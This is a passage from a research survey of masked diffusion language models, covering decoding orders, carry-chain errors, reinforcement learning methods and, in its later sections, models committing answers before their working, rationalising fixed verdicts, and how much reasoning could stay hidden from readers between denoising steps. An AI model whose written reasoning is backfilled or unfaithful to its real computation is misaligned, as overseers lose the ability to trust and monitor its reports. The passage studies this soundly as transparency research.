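| Diffusion, random order | 6.88 | 3.62 | 76.9 |
| Diffusion, highest confidence | 18.51 | 9.44 | 98.5 |
| Diffusion, largest margin | 89.49 | 49.88 | 98.3 |

All three diffusion rows use the same trained network for each kind of puzzle. On Sudoku, changing the policy took the network from solving almost nothing to beating an autoregressive model that had learned from a solver. The margin rule does much better than confidence decoding because a cell often has two candidate digits left. The top digit may then have a probability of 0.5, which can be the highest on the grid, even though the digit is as likely to be wrong as right. The margin rule leaves such cells until later.

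Kim and colleagues also point out that Ye and colleagues' Sudoku set must have been much easier than their own, because a model of the same size with confidence decoding solved every puzzle in it but only 18.51% of the puzzles in theirs. Later models have done better on the hard puzzles. *Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* lists CCDD, a 6-million-parameter hybrid of discrete and continuous diffusion, as solving 94.65% of the ordinary set and 70.73% of the hard one.

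#### Why some orders are hard

Kim and colleagues explain the effect of order with a theoretical argument. In their example, a text lists the colours of some points, then states for many pairs of points whether their colours differ. Writing the text in this order is easy, because each statement follows from two colours already listed. A masked diffusion model also has to learn the reverse task, recovering hidden colours from some of the statements. Kim and colleagues show that, if a standard conjecture from statistical physics holds, no efficient algorithm can do this when certain shares of the tokens are hidden. The denoiser's predictions would then be poor in those cases however long it trains, so a good reveal policy has to avoid them.

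A policy can also learn which situations to avoid. In *Scheduling Thoughts*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose the next position, leaving the denoiser unchanged. They rewarded the orders in which the denoiser gave the true text the highest probability. On Sudoku with a billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 82.0% with the best fixed rule to 91.8%, then to 97.5% when they trained the denoiser further along the learned orders. On GSM8K, LLaDA's share of correct final answers rose from 64% to 76%, but on MBPP the gain was only 1.5 points. They also report that orders designed by experts can be suboptimal, because the steps that seem natural to a person aren't always the ones the denoiser predicts most reliably.

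#### Working backwards from the goal

*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) studies path-finding on a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a centre. The model receives a shuffled list of connections and has to write the path from the centre to the end of one arm. The first move is hard because the model has to trace the whole arm to know which way to go. Working backwards from the end is easy because every point has only one neighbour closer to the centre.

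The diffusion model learned, without being told to, to fill in the path from the goal back to the start. As the graphs grew, the autoregressive model needed far more training examples than the diffusion model, but both could reach perfect accuracy. When Trainin and colleagues asked for the path in reverse, or for only the first move, the two models needed similar amounts of data. They conclude that the diffusion model found an efficient shortcut and did not learn to look ahead.

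#### How far the advantage extends

The advantage depends on the task. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found that masked diffusion beat autoregressive models on Sudoku. But it did not reliably learn to infer a linear formula from examples in the prompt, and its training on path-finding was unstable.

General-purpose models have had less training on puzzles. In *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, a diffusion model and an autoregressive one each solved 19.1% of Countdown problems, and 31.2% when given a written plan. On 150 random Sudokus, *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 78 for the diffusion model LLaDA-flash (100 billion parameters) and 63 for the autoregressive Qwen3-80B-next, neither with special training. These two models differ in many ways besides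 how they generate text, so the gap is weak evidence that diffusion itself helps.

### The confidence shortcut

It is hard to judge whether a model fills a Sudoku in a logical order, because the right order differs from puzzle to puzzle. Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, therefore used long addition, where the order is known. Here is a short example, with the columns numbered from the right:

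```
column     5  4  3  2  1
           3  4  7  2  8
        +  2  5  2  7  6
        ----------------
           6  0  0  0  4
```

Column 1 adds up to 14, so it sends a carry to the left. Columns 2, 3 and 4 form a carry chain, because each adds up to 9 and so passes on a carry only if it receives one. Column 5, the chain head, adds up to 5, so its digit is 6 if a carry arrives and 5 if not. Changing the 8 in column 1 to a 2 would make the sum 59998, so the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the two numbers.

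People avoid this difficulty by working from right to left. Each finished digit shows whether its column sent a carry. In column 4, the two digits add to 9 and the answer digit is 0, so the column must have received a carry and sent one to column 5. If the answer digit were 9, there would be no carry. The head then needs only one small calculation.

#### Why the head comes too early

Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so most chains are short. A model that looks at only the three columns to the right of a digit finds the source of the carry in 999 cases out of 1,000. Random sums therefore reward this shortcut. The model can be confident about a chain head even in the rare sums where the carry comes from further away, and confidence decoding then fills in the head while most of the chain is still blank.

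Kim and No trained a network with two layers and 350,000 parameters on 20,000 random sums of 32-digit numbers, using ordinary random masking. They then tested it on sums with long carry chains. The network filled in one digit per step, and a sum counted as correct only if every digit was right. On sums with chains of 28 columns or more, it got 99.2% right with confidence decoding and 100% when it filled in the digits from right to left. It received no carries or correct digits in either case.

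The difference is only about four sums in 500, but it comes entirely from the reveal order. Chains this long occur in fewer than one in 10²⁷ random sums, so the network had learned a method of addition that worked far beyond its training examples, though confidence decoding sometimes failed to use it.

In the failures that Kim and No examined, the model had used the carry that the head column sends out instead of the one it receives. In the example above, column 5 sends out no carry, so the model would write 5 and get 50004. When the model trained with random masking filled in a head wrongly, a median of 82% of the chain was still hidden.

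#### Training that follows confidence

Random masking trains a model on many partial texts that confidence decoding would never produce. Two methods are designed to remove this mismatch. PUMA reveals the true tokens in order of the model's confidence and trains on the resulting partial texts. PAPL keeps random masking but gives more weight to tokens that the model already predicts well.

Both made long chains much harder. The PUMA and PAPL models still solved 99.9% of ordinary sums, but with confidence decoding they solved 90.8% and 2.6%, respectively, of sums with chains of 28 or more. Filling from right to left restored the PUMA model to 100% but raised the PAPL model only to 3.0%, so a better order could no longer recover a working method of addition from the PAPL model.

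The PUMA model filled in the head before any digit of the chain in 32.9% of cases, compared with 0.2% for random masking. All 751 of these early digits followed the shortcut. The guessed carry happened to be right for 441 of them, so those digits were correct, and the other 310 were wrong.

A PUMA model with 26 times as many parameters still got only 73.0% of the longest chains right with confidence decoding. Remasking during generation helped a little, raising the original PUMA model's accuracy from 90.1% to at most 95.1% in a separate test. Checking the finished answer worked much better, raising accuracy to 99.9%. The program hid each digit in turn, replaced the one to which the model gave the lowest probability given the others, and repeated this until nothing changed. Each round took 33 runs of the network for a 33-digit answer.

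#### The same error in LLaDA

LLaDA's 8-billion-parameter base model also makes this kind of mistake. Kim and No gave it four worked examples and then 200 sums with chains of 28 columns. It failed on 17 sums (8.5%) with confidence decoding and solved all 200 when decoding from right to left. Fifteen of the 17 failures included a wrong chain head, and LLaDA gave those wrong digits an average probability of 0.96.

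Confidence decoding was still far more accurate than random order, which got only 48.5% of the same sums right. Confidence decoding did worst on chains of eight columns, failing 13% of the time, so the problem isn't limited to extremely long chains.

LLaDA's hidden states contain information about which digits are ready to be calculated. Kim and No trained a linear classifier to find blanks whose incoming carry could be determined from the column next to them, then used it to choose which position to fill next. LLaDA's score rose from 165 to 179 out of 180 sums, and the PUMA model's rose from 141 to 180. But the classifier lowered the score of the model trained with random masking from 175 to 167.

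### Errors that support each other

Kim and No repeated the comparison on mazes. The model receives a maze with a start and a goal and must label every open cell as on or off the path between them. The logical procedure is to eliminate dead ends, since a dead end that isn't the start or the goal can't be on the path. Removing one may expose another, and eventually only the path remains.

Long corridors in a maze pose the same difficulty as carry chains, because a cell in the middle of one looks the same whether or not the corridor leads to the goal. In mazes with corridors of at least 60 cells, the model trained with random masking solved 93.0% with confidence decoding and 100% when it filled in the dead ends first. Confidence decoding sometimes did better when corridors were shorter. With corridors of at least 25 cells, it solved 98.6% of mazes, compared with 94.4% for the dead-end order.

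Checking one cell at a time did not repair the mazes. On the long corridors, accuracy stayed at 93.0% for random masking and 56.0% for PAPL, and rose from 67.5% to 68.5% for PUMA. A wrong chain head is usually surrounded by correct digits, so the model can recalculate it when the program hides it. Maze errors, however, cover whole stretches of corridor. In 80% of the failures, the wrong cells formed one continuous path, and 96.8% of the open cells next to a wrong cell were also wrong. If the program hides one cell in a stretch wrongly labelled "off the path", the neighbours on both sides still have that label, and the model gives the hidden cell the same label again.

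These mazes are a clear example of a wrong answer that is stable under denoising, because each wrong label agrees with the others.

### Tasks where the logical order does not help

In three further tasks, a logical order did not consistently improve on confidence decoding:

- ListOps asks for the value of a nested expression, such as the larger of 7 and the smaller of 2 and 5. The model writes the result of every operation, and one wrong intermediate value fails the whole answer. The logical order calculates the inner operations first.
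- Countdown uses four numbers, and the score counts a solution only if its whole chain of calculations is valid. The logical order finishes one calculation before it starts the next.
- Sudoku comes from a collection of very hard puzzles, and the score is the share of blank cells with the right digit. The logical order comes from a solver that fills in forced cells and guesses when there are none.

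The table gives the results for all five tasks, as percentages. Each cell shows confidence decoding first and the logical order second.

| | Random masking | PUMA | PAPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, chains of 28 or more | 99.2 / 100 | 90.8 / 100 | 2.6 / 3.0 |
| Mazes, corridors of 60 or more | 93.0 / 100 | 67.5 / 98.5 | 56.0 / 100 |
| ListOps, five levels deep | 99.6 / 99.6 | 83.0 / 78.2 | 46.6 / 47.8 |
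| Countdown | 53.0 / 49.7 | 31.7 / 31.4 | 51.8 / 46.7 |
| Sudoku | 62.9 / 57.8 | 75.3 / 63.1 | 63.0 / 58.1 |

The ListOps and Countdown scores measure whether the written steps are valid as well as whether the answer is right. On both, the training method mattered more than the reveal order, since a good order can't help if the network hasn't learned the individual steps. On ListOps expressions six levels deep, one level deeper than in training, the model trained with random masking got only 33.0% right with either order.

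On Countdown, the hard part seems to be choosing a plan. When Kim and No revealed a random half of a correct solution, the PUMA model completed 99.2% of the chains validly, compared with 31.7% when it was given only the problem.

Confidence works better in Sudoku, which is an exception. PUMA improved the model by 12 points, and confidence decoding beat the solver's order for every training method. The solver's order is less useful here than in addition because a solver may pick a cell to test whether a digit leads to a contradiction, so knowing which cell comes next does not reveal its digit. When the model is nearly certain of a cell, however, the visible digits usually determine it.

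Kim and No recommend keeping random masking in training and looking for better decoding orders for each task. Their experiments with small models support this advice well on addition and mazes, but there is no agreed decoding order for a solution in ordinary language.

### Logical order in written solutions

Aman (2026), in *LogicDiff*, tried to impose such an order on LLaDA's written solutions. Aman attributes LLaDA's errors to confidence decoding, which leaves connecting words such as "therefore" and "because" until after the model has filled in the numbers that should depend on them. The method leaves LLaDA unchanged and adds a small classifier that predicts the role of each blank from LLaDA's hidden states. The sampler then favours given facts, followed by connecting words, calculated values, the conclusion and finally filler such as articles and punctuation.

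The table shows the percentage of correct final answers. Aman did not check the reasoning steps, so the results don't show whether a more logical order produced more valid reasoning.

| | Confidence decoding | LogicDiff |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no examples in the prompt, 256 tokens | 22.0 | 60.7 |
| MATH-500, no examples in the prompt, 256 tokens | 23.6 | 29.2 |
| GSM8K, eight worked examples, 512 tokens | 70.0 | 70.0 |

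The gain on GSM8K is very large without examples but disappears with eight worked examples. Aman concludes that the examples already show the model how to structure a solution, so imposing an order no longer helps. The two settings also differ in answer length, and Aman did not test the effect of length separately.

The starting score of 22.0% is suspiciously low for LLaDA, possibly because it fills in end-of-text markers first, as it probably did in Jazbec and colleagues' test without blocks. LogicDiff reveals filler last, so part of its gain may come from avoiding this problem.

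The classifier is also less informative than its 98.4% accuracy suggests, because 93.6% of the tokens in its training data are labeled "calculated value". A classifier that always chose that label would be right almost as often.

The fixed order also caused new errors. LogicDiff filled in "55%" instead of "75%" in one problem and "15 mph" instead of "1.5 mph" in another. It filled in both numbers too early, before the surrounding words could help determine them. Aman proposes an order that adapts to how much of the text is visible.

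### What masked diffusion models can compute

Experiments with trained networks can't show whether a failure comes from the training or from a limit of the method itself. Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied the method's limits mathematically. They describe a masked diffusion model as two Transformers. The planner chooses which positions to fill at each step, and may choose filled positions again, while the predictor supplies the tokens.

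Their results show why the planner matters. Suppose the policy is random and the denoiser is perfect for every possible set of visible tokens. The policy may start with the final answer, so the denoiser must be able to get the answer from the question in a single run. Such a model can't solve any problem that is too hard for a single run, however many steps it takes. A planner removes this limit because it can delay the answer until the intermediate results are visible.

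The number of steps matters too:

- With a fixed number of steps, the model can do no more than an ordinary Transformer that answers at once. It can't tell, for example, whether a row of bits of any length contains an even number of ones.
- If the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input length, the model can solve this problem and any other that a machine with a fixed number of internal states could solve by reading the input once. For a row of 1,024 bits, it could combine neighbouring pairs, then pairs of those results, and finish in ten rounds.
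- With one token per step, it can imitate the step-by-step reasoning of an autoregressive model, although in the proof it needs much more space for its output.

An autoregressive model limited to logarithmically many tokens can't solve some of the problems in the second group, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. This gives diffusion an advantage, but only on problems that split into independent parts. For others, such as finding the output of a general logic circuit, computer scientists expect no large gain from working in parallel. Svete and Sabharwal consider autoregressive models more efficient for those problems because the models can reuse stored results.

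All of these results prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Svete and Sabharwal acknowledge this and expect the planning in their constructions to be difficult for Transformers to learn, partly because it requires counting in cycles.

They also prove that the planner and the predictor can be combined into a single model that chooses positions by confidence. In theory, confidence decoding can therefore follow any order that a planner could, as long as the model is confident only about tokens that are ready to be calculated. The usual training loss does not enforce this condition. Under that loss, the model should give a high probability to a guess about a chain head that is right in 999 of 1,000 random sums, even when the rest of the chain is still blank.

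## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Confidence decoding can fill in one digit of a sum before the digits it depends on. It can also fill in the whole final answer before the working above it. The model then writes the working with the answer already in place, and the finished text doesn't show the order in which they were written.

Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, logged an example from LLaDA. Kylar is buying 16 glasses. A glass costs $5, but every second one costs only 60% of that, so the total is 8 × 5 + 8 × 3 = 64 dollars. LLaDA could fill its blanks in any order, and it worked upwards from the bottom:

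- By step 10, it had committed the last line, "Solution: 48".
- By step 20, it had added the sum just above, 30 + 18 = 48.
- By step 40, it had committed the 18 that ends the line before that.
- Over the remaining steps, it filled in the top lines. They calculate the cost of eight full-price glasses as 6 × 5 = 30, work out 60% of 5 as 3.6, and calculate the cost of the other eight as 5 × 3.6 = 18.

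Both cost lines mention eight glasses but multiply by 6 and by 5, the numbers that make the total 48. Valid steps lead to 64, so once 48 was final, anything the model wrote next had to contradict the answer or contain an error.

Autoregressive models have a similar problem. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses "post-hoc reasoning" for cases where a model settles on its answer before it starts the written reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that, in nine open-weight models, the answer often forms inside the network at a different point from where the written reasoning reaches it. Researchers have to examine hidden states or edit the text to infer when an autoregressive model settled on its answer, whereas a log of a diffusion model's denoising steps shows when each token became permanent.

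### How early the answer appears

The denoiser's provisional answer can be right long before the program commits it. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* reports when LLaDA's top candidates first matched the correct answer on GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of solutions in which this had happened after a quarter and after half of the steps.

| | After 25% of steps | After 50% of steps |
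|---|---|---|
| Confidence decoding, blocks of 32 tokens | 7.9 | 24.2 |
| The same, with "Answer:" added in advance | 59.7 | 75.8 |
| Random order, without blocks | 88.5 | 97.2 |

The correct answer appears much earlier in generation when the text includes the word "Answer:", which marks where the answer should go but does not reveal it.

The paper's headline figure of 97.2% comes from a run that changed both the policy and the block length, so it isn't clear which change mattered. In the ordinary setting, three quarters of the right answers became the top candidate only in the second half of the run, when much of the working was already visible. The figures also count only solutions that ended with the right answer, so they don't show how often a wrong answer becomes the top candidate just as early.

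The same researchers used early answers to save time. Their method, Prophet, measures the gap between the top two candidates at the answer positions and fills all the remaining blanks at once when the gap is large enough. On GSM8K, LLaDA stopped after about 160 of 256 steps on average and scored 77.9%, against 77.1% for the full run. The other tokens that Prophet fills in at the end can't have influenced the answer, because they come from the same run of the network as the answer.

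In *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs*, Kim and Choi (2026) studied both right and wrong answers from LaViDa, a diffusion model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. They recorded the step after which the model's top candidate for the answer letter no longer changed. At that step, 89.4% to 98.1% of the text before the answer was still blank, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the share was 98.5% for right answers and 97.1% for wrong ones, so settling on an answer early is no sign that it is correct. A single letter is probably easier to settle early than a number that takes several calculations.

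On a visual search benchmark, blocks of eight tokens cut the blank share from 89.4% to 1.7%, but accuracy fell from 41.9% to 39.8%. Fewer responses contained a usable answer with short blocks, though accuracy among those that did rose by 1.5 points.

### Committing the answer before the working

The top candidate for a position can change until the model commits a token there, after which the token is fixed. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) call a response answer-first if the median step at which the model commits the answer is earlier than the median step at which it commits the reasoning printed above it. They call reasoning committed after the answer "backfill".

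One experiment tested LLaDA on 1,069 GSM8K questions with 512 blanks and two prompts. One prompt specified only the form of the final sentence, and the other added "Let's think step by step". The experiment compared ordinary confidence decoding with frontier gating, which commits tokens only within 16 positions of the leftmost blank.

| | Answer-first responses, ordinary decoding | Correct, ordinary decoding | Correct, frontier gating |
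|---|---|---|---|
| Format instruction only | 15.9 | 76.9 | 82.5 |
| With "step by step" | 24.5 | 74.3 | 83.2 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the model commit its answer first more often, and accuracy fell by 2.6 points under ordinary decoding. Gating raised accuracy by more than this loss. With the format-only prompt, it corrected 59.5% of the wrong answers in answer-first responses but only 16.4% of the other wrong answers. This difference does not establish that committing the answer first caused the errors, because answer-first questions may differ from the rest in other ways.

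The written reasoning helps on these problems. On a separate set of 247 questions, LLaDA got 45.7% right when the prompt forbade working and 77.7% when the prompt allowed it. Gating raised the 77.7% to 84.6%.

On MATH-500, also with 512 blanks, LLaDA gave the answer first 73.9% of the time and backfilled 77% of its reasoning. Gating raised accuracy by 8.1 points. With 1,024 blanks, the backfill fell to 2% and the accuracy gain to 0.4 points. Part of the harm therefore seems to come from a shortage of space, since reasoning written after the answer takes up room but can't change the answer. Dream, which started as an autoregressive model, backfilled only 1–2% at every length.

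#### Delaying only the answer

Gating changes the order of the whole text, so Yeom and colleagues also ran a narrower test. They turned 640 GSM8K questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and placed a single answer slot after 280 blanks for reasoning. In one condition, the program could not fill the answer slot until step 140, about halfway through. In another, it delayed a reasoning token that would otherwise have appeared at about the same time as the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

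| | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 86.7 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 90.6 |
| Dream 7B | 55.3 | 55.8 | 69.7 |

Delaying the answer beat an equal delay elsewhere by 2.5 and 2.2 points for the two LLaDA models and by 13.9 points for Dream. This is the best evidence that committing to an answer early causes errors and that the text written during the delay helps to avoid them. Dream gained the most points partly because it had more errors to correct. The delay closed 25% of the gap to a perfect score for both LLaDA models and 32% for Dream.

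The reserved slot exaggerates the problem, however. LLaDA filled it after about 2% of the steps, but committed the result after 23% in its free-form MATH answers. The wrong options were also answers to other questions, not typical mistakes. Yeom and colleagues add that an early answer isn't a blind guess, because each denoising step processes the whole question. On programming tasks, where the answer is the whole program, gating brought no gain.

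### Asking for the answer first

Some users want the answer printed before the reasoning. A diffusion model can still fill in the answer last, but an autoregressive model has to generate it first. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared answer-first and reasoning-first outputs on GSM8K. With the answer first, the autoregressive model Qwen2.5 lost about 67% of its accuracy. Of the diffusion models, Dream lost about 46% and LLaDA only a few percent.

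They then built arithmetic problems of varying difficulty, in which the model has to find the numbers in a distracting text and then apply a formula. With confidence decoding, LLaDA committed the answer to X + Y + Z after about 10 of 256 steps, and the answer to (X − Y × Z) × W after about 203. With left-to-right decoding, it committed them after 10 and 13 steps. Hard answers had low confidence, so the program postponed them until most of the other text was visible.

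Postponing the hard answers did not make them right, since only one answer at the hardest level was correct. LLaDA scored about 55% on GSM8K whether it printed the answer before or after its working. When Horvitz and colleagues tested the same model, it scored 53.4% in free order and 76.0% from left to right. LLaDA may have lost little by printing the answer first because generating in free order had already removed much of the benefit of its working.

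The findings of Yu and colleagues are compatible with those of Yeom and colleagues. Confidence decoding delays an answer only if the model is unsure of it, so the model still fills in a wrong answer early if that answer looks obvious. The carry-chain errors in long addition arise the same way.

### Justifying a verdict

In fact-checking, writing out more reasoning can make the answer worse. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) gave LLaDA 500 real-world claims with the relevant evidence and asked for a true-or-false verdict and a short justification. LLaDA settled on its verdict within the first few steps, even when the prompt asked for the justification first.

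Devasier then stopped the program from filling in the verdict until a set share of the justification was visible. Accuracy was 86.2% with no delay, 86.6% when the share was 25%, 79.2% at 50% and 71.9% at 90%. LLaDA often favoured the right verdict early on, then switched to a wrong one as the justification grew.

In a further test, Devasier set a wrong verdict in advance and let LLaDA write the justification. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted that verdict and supported the right one. In 37%, LLaDA reached the wrong verdict through a logical error, in 13% it invented facts, and in 6% it failed in some other way. Devasier counts the last three groups, 56% in total, as rationalisation. Another language model sorted the cases, so the exact shares are uncertain.

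Finally, Devasier removed words that gave away the verdict, such as "true" and "unsupported", from these justifications, fixed them in place and let LLaDA fill in only the verdict. Accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% with human-written justifications from the dataset. The justification can therefore change the verdict if it comes first, but in ordinary decoding it usually comes too late to do so.

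Delaying the answer helped on word problems but hurt in Devasier's test, probably because the two tasks use the written reasoning differently. The steps in solving a word problem compute numbers that the question doesn't contain. Devasier's prompt already included the evidence, so the justification added no new information but could add mistakes. Devasier points out that the result may not carry over to multi-step deduction.

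### Writing the working for a known answer

Horvitz and colleagues deliberately used the ability to write reasoning for a fixed answer. Before generation starts, their method, reasoning-as-infilling, puts a phrase such as "The answer is" near the end of the blanks, leaving the positions before it for reasoning and the ten after it for the answer. The denoiser then gives probabilities for those ten positions at every step.

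The program can stop early by adding up the entropies of the answer positions and skipping the rest of the reasoning when the sum falls below a threshold. The sum is an upper limit on the uncertainty of the whole answer. On GSM8K, this made LLaDA 1.3 times as fast and lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 78.6%, so roughly the last quarter of the steps made little difference to the answers.

In one example, about income from selling eggs, the program stopped when the only visible reasoning was "To determine", and the answer, 18, was correct. When prompted for the answer with no reasoning, LLaDA gave 14.

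A second use is to fix the correct answer and let the model write the steps that lead to it. An autoregressive model can't do this directly, because it can't condition on text that comes later. Horvitz and colleagues gave LLaDA the right answers to the 1,419 GSM8K training problems it had failed, out of 7,473, then had two other models rate the reasoning it wrote. One model rated 38% of the solutions as correct, and the other rated 43% as correct.

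These ratings are among the few measurements of reasoning steps, although the raters are language models. They show that reasoning written to fit a known answer can be valid. In one problem, Ms Warren runs at 6 mph for 20 minutes and walks at 2 mph for 30 minutes. LLaDA first claimed that she walked 2 miles, for a total of 4. With the answer 3 in place, it correctly calculated that she walked 1 mile.

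More than half of the solutions still failed, even though their final answers were right. In one problem, Tommy needs 48 pounds of flour, and the cheapest way to get it is five 10-pound bags for $50. With the answer 50 in place, LLaDA wrote that 48 / 10 = 4 bags, that they cost 4 × 10 = 40 dollars, and that the answer is 50. Another solution contained the line "15000 − 3000 = 2000" because the answer was 2,000.

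Such solutions can still be useful for training. Horvitz and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA's base model on solutions the model had written for the known answers to the GSM8K training problems. Its test accuracy rose from 51.2% to 66.1%, compared with 64.6% after training on the human-written solutions, about 12% of which were cut off at the beginning to fit the length limit. These scores count correct answers, so they don't show whether the fine-tuned model reasons more validly.

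#### Scoring the working by the answer

The answer slot also gives a way to score unfinished reasoning. If a* is the known correct answer, the score is

Σ over the answer positions j of log p_θ(a*_j | question, visible reasoning)

This score measures how probable the right answer has become. On GSM8K solutions that LLaDA wrote from left to right, it predicted the final result during generation better than a separate 7-billion-parameter model trained to grade reasoning steps.

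Horvitz and colleagues repeated the test with two autoregressive models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They added "The answer is" to the models' unfinished solutions and measured the probability of the right answer. These probabilities were much less informative until late in the text. But each model scored its own solutions, so the models weren't tested on the same text. The comparison also left out roughly half of the autoregressive models' solutions because they exceeded the length limit.

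The researchers also averaged the score over all steps for each of the 1,419 solutions that LLaDA had written with the correct answer already in place. This average predicted which solutions one of the raters would call correct with an AUROC of 0.74. Since every solution had the right answer, the score must reflect something about the reasoning itself. This links a diffusion model's probabilities to the validity of its steps, but only when the correct answer is known.

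### Computation between the denoising steps

In DiffusionGemma, the order in which tokens appear isn't a complete record either, because the model passes vectors as well as tokens from one denoising step to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* measures how much reasoning this could hide by using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something a person can read. DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 if the state between steps is unreadable, and 1.1 times if it is readable. The higher figure is a worst case, because most runs stop well before the limit of 48 steps.

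To find out which applies, they rebuilt each vector using only the tokens the model gave a probability above 0.03. Scores on mathematics, science and programming benchmarks stayed the same. They then looked at these tokens in responses to 800 user prompts. Even in the first steps, more than 85% were the final token at that position or a nearby one, or a word of similar meaning. The vectors therefore mostly carry readable guesses about the final text.

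DiffusionGemma sometimes places an answer before its working and corrects it once the working is more developed, as in the calculation that ended at −25. At other times it settles on an answer early and does not correct it.

The final text can also leave out part of the reasoning. One prompt asks for a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. DiffusionGemma sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate the next numbers and only then replaced it with "Gold".

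A log of the steps would show the missing digit but not the full order of events. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) recorded when DiffusionGemma first accepted each token. On GSM8K, the rank correlation between acceptance order and position was 0.51, where 1 means strictly left to right. The model accepted about 25 tokens at a time, so the log often can't show which of two tokens came first. For structured data in JSON, the correlation was close to zero.

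Long answers are easier to follow because only text passes from one block to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* gives this as a possible reason why another model could infer what had influenced a response about as well from DiffusionGemma's output as from Gemma 4's.

### Cause and validity

Whether the working is valid is a separate question from whether it produced the answer. The solution about Ms Warren is valid, but it did not produce the answer 3, because the researchers supplied that in advance. The order in which the text was written doesn't affect whether each step follows from the previous ones.

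Conversely, the answers to the egg and flour problems were correct without valid written reasoning. Invalid reasoning can even produce a correct answer, as in the first solution to the problem about Ben's marbles.

A researcher can test whether a line contributed to the answer by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes, as Devasier did with the justifications. This test doesn't establish whether the line is valid, which requires checking it against the problem and the lines before it.

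## Training and checking for correctness

A model trained only to fit text learns common mistakes along with correct solutions. Developers can encourage correct answers by rewarding them in further training. They can also have another program check the model's output during or after generation.

### Rewarding the right answer

Reinforcement learning needs only problems whose answers a script can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and the script checks the final answers. Training then makes the attempts that reached a correct answer more probable and the others less probable.

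The usual method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It gives each attempt an advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model tries the problem about Ben's marbles six times and gets it right twice, for a reward of 1 each time. The average is 0.33 and the standard deviation 0.47, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.41 and each wrong one −0.71. For every token of every attempt, training then tries to increase

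advantage × (new probability of the token / old probability of the token)

Limits on this ratio and a penalty for diverging from the original model keep each update small. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, regardless of how important its step is.

An autoregressive model can compute all these probabilities in one run over the finished text, because each token depends only on the tokens to its left. In a diffusion model, a token's probability depends on which other tokens were visible when the program filled it in. The probability of the whole denoising path is the product of these token probabilities, which is the earlier formula for a route, leaving out the policy's choice of positions. Computing it exactly takes one run per step, so an answer of 256 tokens written two at a time needs 128 runs. Training has to repeat this computation after every update because the model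 has changed.

d1, a 2025 method, combines fine-tuning on 1,000 worked solutions with a cheap form of GRPO called diffu-GRPO. It hides the whole answer and reads every token's probability from a single run. In an earlier example, a program wrote "18 − 9 = 9 left" in three steps, and the product of the six probabilities at the moment of commitment was 0.50. With every position blank, the same six tokens had probabilities with a product of only 0.13. The shortcut therefore trains the model's guesses at a blank answer, although the model wrote most of the tokens with others already visible.

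### Two better estimates

*d2* (2026) offers two ways to estimate the true probability more closely. The first, StepMerge, cuts the path into N segments and runs the network once at the start of each. In the example, using one run for the first two steps and another for the third gives 0.29. StepMerge is the same as d1's shortcut when N = 1, and it is exact when each step has its own segment.

The paper proves that for L tokens and T steps the error is at most

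L × log(T/N + 1) + L × ε

where ε measures how much the predictions can change within a segment. This bound is loose. When N equals T the true error is zero, but the first term alone is still L × log 2. The measurements are more convincing. The error for LLaDA fell steadily as N grew, and on Sudoku N = 16 worked as well as 32 or 64 with much less computation. Small values of N did not reliably lead to a good model.

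The second estimate, AnyOrder, is exact and takes one run, but it works only for networks with restricted attention. A blank may attend only to itself and the visible tokens, and a visible token only to itself and tokens filled in earlier. What a visible token can attend to therefore never changes, so a single run can reproduce the predictions from every step. For this run, the program places a row of blanks after the finished answer and lets each one attend only to itself and the tokens that came before it in the reveal order.

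LLaDA was not built this way. When applied to LLaDA, AnyOrder gave an average log-probability of −3.05 per token, but the true value was −0.13. These correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.05 and 0.88. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the right kind of attention, AnyOrder raised GSM8K accuracy from 62% to 67%, while diffu-GRPO reached 63%.

The table shows the percentage of correct final answers after StepMerge training that started from LLaDA. LLaDA 1.5 learned from pairs of better and worse responses, and wd1 is another reinforcement learning method that relies on the one-run estimate.

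| | Sudoku | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 11.8 | 19.9 | 75.7 | 35.4 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 12.5 | 23.4 | 78.6 | 36.8 |
| d1 | 22.1 | 42.2 | 82.1 | 40.2 |
| wd1 | 25.2 | 51.2 | 82.3 | 39.0 |
| d2 (StepMerge) | 91.9 | 56.6 | 85.0 | 41.6 |

The gain is large on Sudoku and small on MATH-500. A better estimate is not always the main source of improvement. With Dream as the starting model, diffu-GRPO alone raised Sudoku accuracy from 14% to 79%, and StepMerge added another 12 points.

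### Matching a reweighted distribution

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization*, begin by writing down the distribution they want. If p_ref(o | q) is the original model's probability of answer o to question q, the target is

p*(o | q) = p_ref(o | q) × e^(r/α) / Z

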